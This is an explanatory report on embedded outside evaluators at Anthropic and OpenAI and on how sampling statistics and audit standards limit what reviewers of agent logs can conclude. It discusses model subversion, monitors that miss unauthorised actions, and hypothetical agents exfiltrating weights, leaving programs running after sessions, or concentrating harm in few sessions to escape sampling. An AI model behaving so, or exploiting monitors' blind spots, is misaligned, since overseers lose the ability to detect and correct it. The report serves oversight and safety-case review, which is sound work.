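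Wijk and colleagues had roughly 1,300 transcripts and could not read most of them themselves. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The three people on site for six days had a couple of hundred hours between them. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. Over a hundred of the transcripts came from agents running on the same model.

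The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to check their work, but a message or a line of reasoning seldom made sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer substantially to the agents. They caught some of the agents' errors only after some time and expect that others remain. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. During its first two visits, the team thought "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, meant a phase of a project. On the third visit it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, and that the agent it usually referred to had organised much of the work.

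OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They worked out with OpenAI how to describe the redactions. At the top of the report, they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before OpenAI published it, and they did not check its claims.

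### METR at Anthropic

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly committed to embedded assessments. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Outside those categories, Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

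CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the hidden text. A few months earlier, Anthropic had held a veto over METR's reviews of its risk reports. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks.

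Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- **Narrow review.** The evaluator investigates a limited question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **Wider information.** The evaluator learns more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public.
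- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator has similar publication rights and can also use internal systems much as staff do. Only METR has reached this tier.

A director who hears that "external evaluators" reviewed a risk report should therefore ask which tier they were in. SecureBio may do excellent work on its chapter, but if it published nothing critical, readers could not tell whether it had found nothing to criticize or had failed to get approval to publish.

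### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. All four are called "embedded assessors", but their agreements differ so much that the label is a poor guide to what each can find out.

Apollo Research has the most precisely defined task. Six of its staff will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. thezvi quotes the four claims they will examine:

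1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims need very different evidence. To test the first, Apollo needs training data, the rewards the model received and a record of what engineers changed along the way. It can test the second largely by itself if it has the models and enough computing power. The third claim is that something never happened, so in principle it covers every occasion on which staff used a model. Apollo's access extends only to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Even a thorough search that found nothing would support the third claim only for those models and periods.

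Within those limits, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs and any available reasoning traces and rewards. It will also be able to query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information on the grounds mentioned earlier, but not merely because it looks bad. Many documents are embarrassing and also contain trade secrets, so an outsider can't easily tell why a company withheld one. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers this right an essential part of the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining claims, each listing the questions it could not assess.

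As an invented example, suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that one monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Under Apollo's rule on statements by employees, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs itself or OpenAI formally attested that the monitor was off. The rule keeps office rumour out of a public report, and a formal attestation commits the company in a way that a chat with an engineer does not. But if the logs are out of scope and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only the refusal, so readers will know that something is missing but not what it is.

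The engineer would also have to be one of the employees OpenAI has authorised to talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. An employee with a concern that management would rather keep quiet is therefore unlikely to raise it with Apollo. In METR's 2025 pilot review, by contrast, Anthropic let METR contact its employees privately.

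METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does, but a narrower scope. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI concedes in the footnotes to its announcement that this is less expansive than the assessment METR proposed in October. METR wrote then that outside experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. The scope of that test was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

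Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after training capture behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so directors will be able to read the results that the public report must omit. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, when, according to Infobae, it intends to study how OpenAI uses such test results to decide whether a model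 is ready for release.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is engineering help rather than a check on a safety case.

The three arrangements with the clearest terms compare as follows.

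| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
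| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Relevant code, training data, training runs and intermediate models | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, details of model architecture | Anything that is infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Any further access that Transluce requests |
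| Talking to staff | As colleagues do, outside the withheld categories | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in predefined categories | Redactions can cover evidence; staff statements need attestation or independent proof | Editorial control, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Comment on limits | METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo can explain redactions, refusals and unanswered questions | Transluce will report its requests and OpenAI's answers |

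By default, METR can see everything at Anthropic except what Anthropic has listed as off limits. Apollo and Transluce can see what OpenAI has listed for them, and they have to ask for anything else. This difference matters most for problems nobody has thought of yet, because a reviewer can't request access to a system whose existence she doesn't suspect.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the terms. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI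 had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators on the Hugging Face investigation. He said Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted "to quietly walk back" the promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

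In early December, Alex Meinke, the head of research at Apollo, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the pilot's assessors the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, he said that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as one part of a model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from judging credibly whether OpenAI's systems behave as intended. In a memo, Nightingale called the access insufficient for Apollo's assessment and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

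Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Chen, the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and Apollo can request more.

Chen's answer doesn't really contradict Meinke's central complaint, which was about breadth. Chen presented the run as a large amount of material, which it surely is, but it covers only reinforcement learning, one stage of a model's training. It can provide good evidence about whether that run rewarded subversion, but little about other stages of training or other models, and almost none about what models did when staff used them at work. If Meinke has described the scope correctly, Apollo could examine part of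 its first claim properly but would have hardly any basis for the third.

Also in OpenAI's favor, Infobae reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. The scope of the "initial access" may also widen. But OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers wrong. Until one of them publishes a request and OpenAI's reply, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is withholding evidence or the two sides are still negotiating over a badly drafted scope. OpenAI's directors can find out by asking management for a list of Apollo's requests and the reply to each.

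At least the public knows about the disagreement while the assessment is still under way and there is time to change the terms.

### Too few people, too many records

Embedding reviewers in the company removes some scope limits. A company that won't email its monitoring code to a non-profit may let two researchers read it on a locked-down laptop in its building. Embedded reviewers also don't depend entirely on documents someone has prepared for them, and they can follow up an odd result the same day.

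Employee-level access doesn't give reviewers more hours. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such access also means "employee-level volume", and that six people would spend most of their capacity just keeping up. He offered no figures, and his firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his point. In the invented case, six people doing nothing else would need about three years to read one quarter's logs. Reviewers can have AI agents read the logs, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but then they have to estimate how much the agents miss.

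Some evidence is unavailable even to reviewers inside the company. A session that nobody logged is still missing, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unavailable even to people in the building. Legal privilege still applies, so METR's team at Anthropic may never read the lawyers' account of an incident. The exclusion of model architecture could also matter. METR's earlier finding that monitoring models' reasoning is likely to work depended partly on facts about how the models are built, and METR may still have to take Anthropic's word for those facts.

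Reviewers who work on site still need an invitation from the company. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Working beside a company's staff for months could increase such pressure, because reviewers may find it harder to criticise people they know personally.

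The systems also keep changing. The summer test at OpenAI covered the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that monitoring during the exercise. The company later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

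## What does a clean sample say about the evidence nobody read?

Even six people with an employee's access can read only a small share of a company's logs, so their conclusions about the rest are inferences. If a reviewer chooses sessions at random, she can calculate how strong that inference is. The calculation is short, and a director who knows it can judge most claims like "we checked a sample and found no problems".

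In the invented monitoring case, suppose the agent could change systems that other people rely on in half of the quarter's 400,000 sessions. The reviewer considers only those 200,000. She counts a session as bad if the agent took a serious unauthorised action and the monitor didn't flag it. She draws 300 sessions from the full list herself, because the calculation fails if the company picks them. She reads all 300 and finds no bad ones.

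### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of the 200,000 sessions that are bad. A randomly drawn session is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* sessions in a row are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The reviewer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be a one-in-20 event, and rules out that value and anything higher. She therefore solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

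*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A reviewer who finds no bad sessions in a sample of 300 can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2,000 of the 200,000 sessions (1%) are bad, but she can't say that none are.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons to remember it whenever a study of more than 30 patients reports no complications. A few AI researchers now report their results this way. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models turned plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models 604 times, and every final version passed an automatic check. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for the mixture of models and prompts it tested.

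"95% confidence" is easy to misread. It means that if 1% or more of the sessions were bad, at most one random sample in 20 would come out clean. Lower rates would produce clean samples much more often:

| Bad sessions among the 200,000 | Chance that a random sample of 300 contains none |
|---|---|
| 20 | 97% |
| 200 | 74% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 5% |

The 2,000 is also an upper limit, not an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using the upper bound in later calculations as a precaution may backfire. A board that multiplied 2,000 by the cost of a serious incident might shut down agents that had done nothing wrong. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, in which the reviewer states what she believed about *p* beforehand and updates it with the sample. The difficulty is that the result depends on her starting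 belief. If she treats every value of *p* as equally likely, she expects about 660 bad sessions. If she starts from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that is meant to be neutral, she expects half as many. Winkler and colleagues therefore want the starting belief to include whatever people know about the problem.

The share of sessions the reviewer read matters little. The size of a large population has almost no effect on the sample an auditor needs, according to both the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British audit regulator's edition of the international standard on sampling, and its American counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. A clean sample of 300 from all 400,000 sessions would also give a bound of 1%, but 1% would then be 4,000 sessions. If a company doubles its use of agents and the reviewer keeps reading 300 sessions, the percentage in her report stays the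 same while the number of bad sessions it allows doubles.

A clean sample is also very weak evidence of how good the monitor is. Suppose agents took ten serious unauthorised actions in the quarter and the monitor missed all ten. The reviewer's sample would still be clean more than 98% of the time. The evidence for the monitor's catch rate comes from the test with planted sessions, in which it caught 192 of 200. The same kind of calculation, adjusted for eight misses, shows only that the true catch rate for such sessions is at least about 93%, which is below the minimum of 95% claimed in the safety case. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would require no more than four misses.

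### When the reviewer misses things

So far we have assumed that the reviewer notices every bad session she opens. In practice she will overlook some, because a harmful command in a long log can look like routine work.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they try to show that a population is free of an infection, because diagnostic tests miss some cases. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* sets out the correction. The chance that a randomly chosen individual tests positive is the chance of a true positive plus the chance of a false alarm. If the reviewer checks every suspicious session until she has weeded out the false alarms, only true positives remain. With a detection rate of *d*, their probability is *d* × *p*, so *dp* takes the place of *p*:

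(1 − *dp*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/(*dn*)

If the reviewer notices half of the bad sessions she reads, the bound doubles to about 2%, or 4,000 sessions. If she notices one in ten, it rises to about 10%, or 20,000 sessions, although she could still truthfully report that she read 300 and found nothing.

The bound depends on the detection rate *d* multiplied by the number of sessions read *n*, so reading more carefully can make up for reading fewer sessions, and vice versa, up to a point. In 25 hours the reviewer can read 300 sessions at five minutes each or 150 at ten minutes each. The smaller sample gives the better bound if the extra time raises her detection rate from 30% to 90%, but the larger sample does if the rate rises only from 50% to 60%.

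Other fields treat the detection rate as basic information. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical researchers to check any claim that a treatment had no serious side effects by asking how thoroughly the study looked for them, and how many patients it followed for how long. The international standard for inspecting plant shipments, as described by NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, lists the efficacy of detection as a parameter of a sampling plan, alongside the confidence level and the sample size. AI developers seldom provide an equivalent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability and could use them to measure how often a test reveals that capability, but almost none report the result.

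Even a measured detection rate is an average over particular kinds of problem. The reviewer may always notice deleted files but never notice data leaving through an approved tool. If a test used equal numbers of both, her detection rate would be 50% and the corrected bound would be 2%. But if every bad session in the logs involved data leaving that way, she would find nothing however many sessions she read. The correction works only if the problems used to measure *d* resemble the ones in the logs.

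### How rare events defeat a sample

Two thousand missed serious actions in a quarter would be an extraordinary failure, and staff would probably notice it without an audit. Twenty is a more realistic worry. The sample needed to find at least one bad session grows quickly as bad sessions become rarer:

| Bad sessions among the 200,000 | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one | Reading time at five minutes each |
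|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 200 | 2,970 | 250 hours |
| 20 | 27,800 | 2,300 hours |
| 1 | 190,000 | 15,800 hours |

If 20 of the 200,000 sessions are bad, a sample of *n* misses any particular one with probability 1 − *n*/200,000. It misses all 20 with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/200,000)^20, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 27,800. Reading that many sessions would take one person more than a year, and the calculation assumes that she recognizes every bad session she reads. If she recognizes only half of them, she would need to read about 55,600 sessions to reach the same 5%.

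Tests of a model have the same problem. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 299 clean trials to put the failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The last figure is slightly higher than the 27,800 for 20 in 200,000, which is the same rate, because the supply of prompts is unlimited, whereas each log a reviewer reads from a fixed set leaves fewer unread. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

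Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. Suppose a board wants to know whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it should change the board's mind considerably. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower one. A test can therefore be good evidence about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones, and the developer can work out which before running it.

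When bad sessions are rare, an AI model that reads every session can be more likely to find one than a human who reads a sample, even if the model misses most of them. Suppose a model reads all 200,000 sessions and catches only one bad session in five. If there are 20 bad sessions, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.8^20, or about 1%. A perfect human reader with a sample of 300 would miss all of them 97% of the time. This favours the approach of the Hugging Face investigators, who had AI agents do most of the reading. However, the 1% figure assumes that the misses are independent. If all 20 sessions use the same trick and the model doesn't recognise it, the model will miss all 20. The model may also raise false alarms, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of the sessions, people would need about 167 hours to check them.

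Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that it would produce the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats it 1,000 times. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries, they forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

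A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision, though much better than learning nothing about rare failures. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of all tests of the riskiest query. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The reviewer in the monitoring case couldn't apply it to her logs, because each log records only one run. She would need the model and a way to restart it many times from the same situation.

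Nuclear inspectors decide how rare an event they need to find based on how much damage it could do. The International Atomic Energy Agency's target, described in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, is the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective for someone to have acquired a significant quantity of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes that the operator takes all the material from as few items as possible, which makes the theft hard to find by sampling.

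A board can similarly ask how few sessions an agent would need to do serious harm. If the answer is 20, the reviewer needs a sample of about 27,800 sessions. If the answer is one, she has to read 190,000 of the 200,000 sessions, and the board should look for another kind of evidence. An agent trying to avoid detection would have the same incentive as the operator, to do as much as possible in as few sessions as possible.

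### Reading more where more is at stake

In a simple random sample, every session is equally likely to be picked. Suppose the agent held administrator rights over the company's security systems in 2,000 of the 200,000 sessions. A random sample of 300 will contain about three of these. If all three are clean, the reviewer can conclude only that fewer than 63% of the administrator sessions are bad.

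Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. If the reviewer reads 150 administrator sessions and 150 ordinary ones and finds nothing wrong, she can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of each group is bad, which is 40 administrator sessions and about 4,000 ordinary ones. She has learned far more about the sessions that could do the most damage, but the bound on the ordinary ones doubles. Her confidence that both bounds hold is also lower, at about 90%. The FRC adds that auditors can project results only to the stratum they came from, so she can't use the clean administrator sessions as evidence about the ordinary ones.

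Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk, such as one where a single error could exceed the total error they can tolerate. Reading all 2,000 administrator sessions would take one person about 167 hours, or roughly a month of work. This would eliminate sampling risk for that group, though the reviewer could still overlook something.

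Auditors also weight the draw by value. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual pounds or dollars from a ledger and examine the invoices that contain them, so a £100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to come up as a £1,000 one. For agents, the weights would represent possible harm. If an administrator session counts for 100 points and an ordinary one for one, the population has 398,000 points, about half of them in administrator sessions. A clean sample of 300 points gives 95% confidence that bad sessions hold less than about 1% of the total, or 4,000 points. That allows at most 40 bad administrator sessions, 4,000 ordinary ones, or a mixture. This is about as informative as the stratified sample, but a single 95% statement covers both groups.

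Auditors can weight a sample by monetary value, but someone has to decide how many points each agent gets. If the developer's permission records omit an agent's route to the security systems, that agent gets only one point and will probably never be sampled. Financial audits have a similar weakness, since an invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is a tenth as likely to be selected. The weights should therefore reflect what an agent could actually reach, and the reviewer should include some ordinary sessions in case the records are wrong.

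Sessions also come in batches, since a company may start 50 agents with the same instructions. If the reviewer draws each session separately from the full list, her bound on last quarter's sessions holds no matter how the bad ones cluster. Picking 30 machines and reading ten sessions on each is often easier, but sessions on one machine tend to resemble one another, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

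Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions per machine and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than any two sessions) to 1 (identical). With ten sessions per machine and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 sessions count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the sessions on each machine are identical, the reviewer has in effect read 30, and the bound is about 10%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate and that a proper analysis would model the similarity directly.

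Researchers who expect clustering often collect extra samples. For *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation*, the calculated sample size for detecting an infection rate of 1% was about 300 birds. The researchers collected samples equivalent to 1,000 birds from each shed on each visit, partly because infected birds might cluster.

Repeated runs can also make a test look larger than it is. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

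### The auditors' rules

Financial auditors have used samples for so long that their standards cover many of the disputes reviewers of AI logs are likely to have. AS 2315 dates from 1983. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), a recent Irish edition of the international standard, still defines non-sampling risk and anomalies as the British edition did in 2009. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed revising three related standards, including the one on audit evidence, but not ISA 530.

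Both standards distinguish sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by applying the same procedure to every item, and a larger sample reduces it. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as choosing the wrong procedure or failing to recognise an error in an item examined. The PCAOB's example of a wrong procedure is sampling recorded entries to find missing ones. Sampling the logs to look for unlogged sessions would be the same mistake. ISA 530 also requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

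Before drawing a sample, auditors decide how much error they can accept. For a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, this limit is the tolerable rate of deviation. The PCAOB gives an example with a 5% tolerable rate and a sample of 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. This is the rule of three again, since 3/60 is 5%. If the auditor finds two or more, they may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high, because a population with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer deviations in about 42% of such samples.

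When auditors find errors in a sample of the accounts, they project them to the whole population. In another PCAOB example, the auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. Under the same rule, a company could not report that the reviewer "found one problem, since fixed". One bad session among the 150 ordinary sessions sampled projects to 1,320 across that stratum, while one among the 150 administrator sessions projects to about 13, though those 13 could still be more serious.

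A company may reply that the bad session was a one-off. ISA 530 allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest of the population. The FRC's edition also suggests looking for a feature that the errors share, such as a location or a period, and then examining every item that has it. If the bad session began with a faulty instruction template, the reviewer can search for every session that used the template, and she will learn far more from those than from another random sample.

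ISA 530 requires an auditor to count a selected item as a deviation or misstatement if she can't test it and has no suitable alternative procedure. The PCAOB ordinarily requires the same for tests of controls. Suppose the company says that six of the 300 selected sessions contain privileged material and can't be shown. The reviewer would count all six as bad, which projects to 4,000 bad sessions across the full population. This may badly overstate the problem, but it gives the company a reason to find another way to show her what happened in those six.

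Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. An appendix to AS 2315 multiplies four risks: that an account is prone to error, that the company's controls fail to catch the error, that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and that the sample misses it. If the first three are 100%, 50% and 30%, the sample can have a 33% chance of missing the error and the overall risk is still about 5%. At a 1% flaw rate, this would reduce the reviewer's sample from 300 sessions to about 110. The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. In the monitoring case, the engineers who built the monitor, the staff who planted the bad sessions and the reviewer may all have overlooked the same trick, in which case the other evidence doesn't justify a smaller sample.

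The appendix also assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible, because the PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make it so. (An amended version of the paragraph on non-sampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.) The assumption is reasonable for an auditor comparing an invoice with a delivery note but poor for someone reading agent logs, who may miss half of the problems when nobody has measured the share they miss. An AI reviewer who follows the standards' sampling rules exactly can still produce a bound that is far too low.

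### Bad sessions and next quarter's models

The auditors' methods suit some parts of a safety case very well. The monitoring case claims that an engineer looks at every urgent alert within 30 minutes, and the company has response times for 1,500 alerts. Each response was either on time or late, so the reviewer will hardly ever misjudge one. If she samples 60 and all were on time, fewer than about 5% were late. A board might accept that rate, because a late response does damage only if the alert was dangerous. The PCAOB similarly notes that a payment without a record of approval may still be legitimate.

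A single serious unauthorised action can matter more than the rate. If the reviewer finds one bad session among her 300, the upper bound rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. But if an agent in that session copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, the board has learned that its agents can do this and that the monitor doesn't stop them. A report that gave only rates would leave out this finding, the most important one in the review. Kaur makes a similar argument about testing, where one harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it, while a clean result gives almost no evidence about whether it is. The standards also require auditors to consider the nature and cause of an error along with its frequency, and to investigate fraud more widely than a mistake.

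The sample also comes from past sessions, but the safety case makes a claim about the next quarter. Under ISA 530, an auditor samples the same data that she wants a conclusion about. She can do this for a company's annual accounts because the year has ended and she can sample from all of it, but next quarter's sessions don't exist yet.

Surgeons use the rule of three to judge the risk to their next patient from past operations, which is sensible as long as the patients and the operation stay much the same. The same inference would be just as sensible for agents if the model, its tools and its tasks stayed the same. Even then, it is weaker if bad sessions come in batches. For example, last quarter's 200,000 sessions may have come from only 40 instruction templates, and next quarter's templates will be new.

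If the company replaces the model, the argument mostly fails. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate on another unless something links the two. A reviewer who had read all 200,000 sessions without a single mistake would still have read none from the new model. The company could first run the new model under tight restrictions and let her read 300 of those sessions, which would take another 25 hours. If they were all clean, the bound would again be 1% for the new model under those restrictions.

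## Which claims must be checked before the whole case can be believed?

A reviewer can learn about the sessions in the logs from a random sample, but the conclusion of the monitoring case depends on more than those sessions. Suppose she establishes beyond doubt that the monitor flags at least 95% of serious unauthorised actions and that engineers answer urgent alerts in time. She has then verified two of the three claims and covered nearly all the evidence by volume. The third claim, that the logs are complete, depends on an inventory of machines that may be only a few pages long. If the board thinks there is only a 70% chance that this claim is true, the case can't justify more than 70% confidence in its conclusion.

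A safety case can also fail when every claim in it is true. Suppose an agent can leave behind a program that starts after its session has ended. The session logs don't record what the program does, and no claim covers it because nobody who wrote the safety case thought of it. The reviewer could read all 400,000 logs without seeing any damage, and checking each claim would give her no reason to look for such programs. She therefore has to ask whether the claims are sufficient as well as true.

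### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a conclusion needs *n* claims, all of which must be true. Call the doubt about a claim *d*, meaning the probability that it is false. The argument fails if at least one claim is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. So

P(all claims true) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

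Safety engineers call this calculation the sum of doubts. With ten necessary claims at 95% confidence each, the doubts add up to 50%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the whole case is only 50%. A director who hears that the company is "95% confident in every claim" could easily assume that it is about 95% confident in the conclusion. If reviewers raise confidence in four of the claims to 99%, the doubts fall to 4 × 1% + 6 × 5% = 34%, and the guaranteed minimum rises to 66%. Complete certainty about those four would raise it only to 70%.

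Raising confidence in a claim from 95% to 99% takes a fairly good check. If the reviewer's check would expose a false claim four times out of five, and she finds nothing wrong, the chance that the claim is false falls from 5% to about 1%. With a check that would expose a false claim only half the time, it falls to about 2.6%.

The sum of doubts is a worst case. The actual figure depends on whether the claims tend to fail together:

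| How the doubts are related | Ten claims at 95% | Four of them raised to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| No two claims are ever false together | 50% | 66% |
| The claims are independent | 60% | 71% |
| The doubts overlap as much as possible | 95% | 95% |

The middle row comes from multiplying the confidences, which is valid only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is false wouldn't change your confidence in the others. Claims in an AI safety case are seldom independent. All ten might depend on the model behaving in use as it does in tests. If there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, and nothing else can go wrong, the ten claims are either all true or all false, and confidence in the whole case is 95%.

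If necessary claims share a cause of failure, they are more likely to all be true than multiplying their separate probabilities would indicate. Two lines of evidence for the same claim, however, provide less assurance together if they share a cause of failure. If one test leaves 5% doubt and another leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5% if they fail independently, but as much as 5% if they share a blind spot. A reviewer should therefore find out early what a developer's layers of defence have in common.

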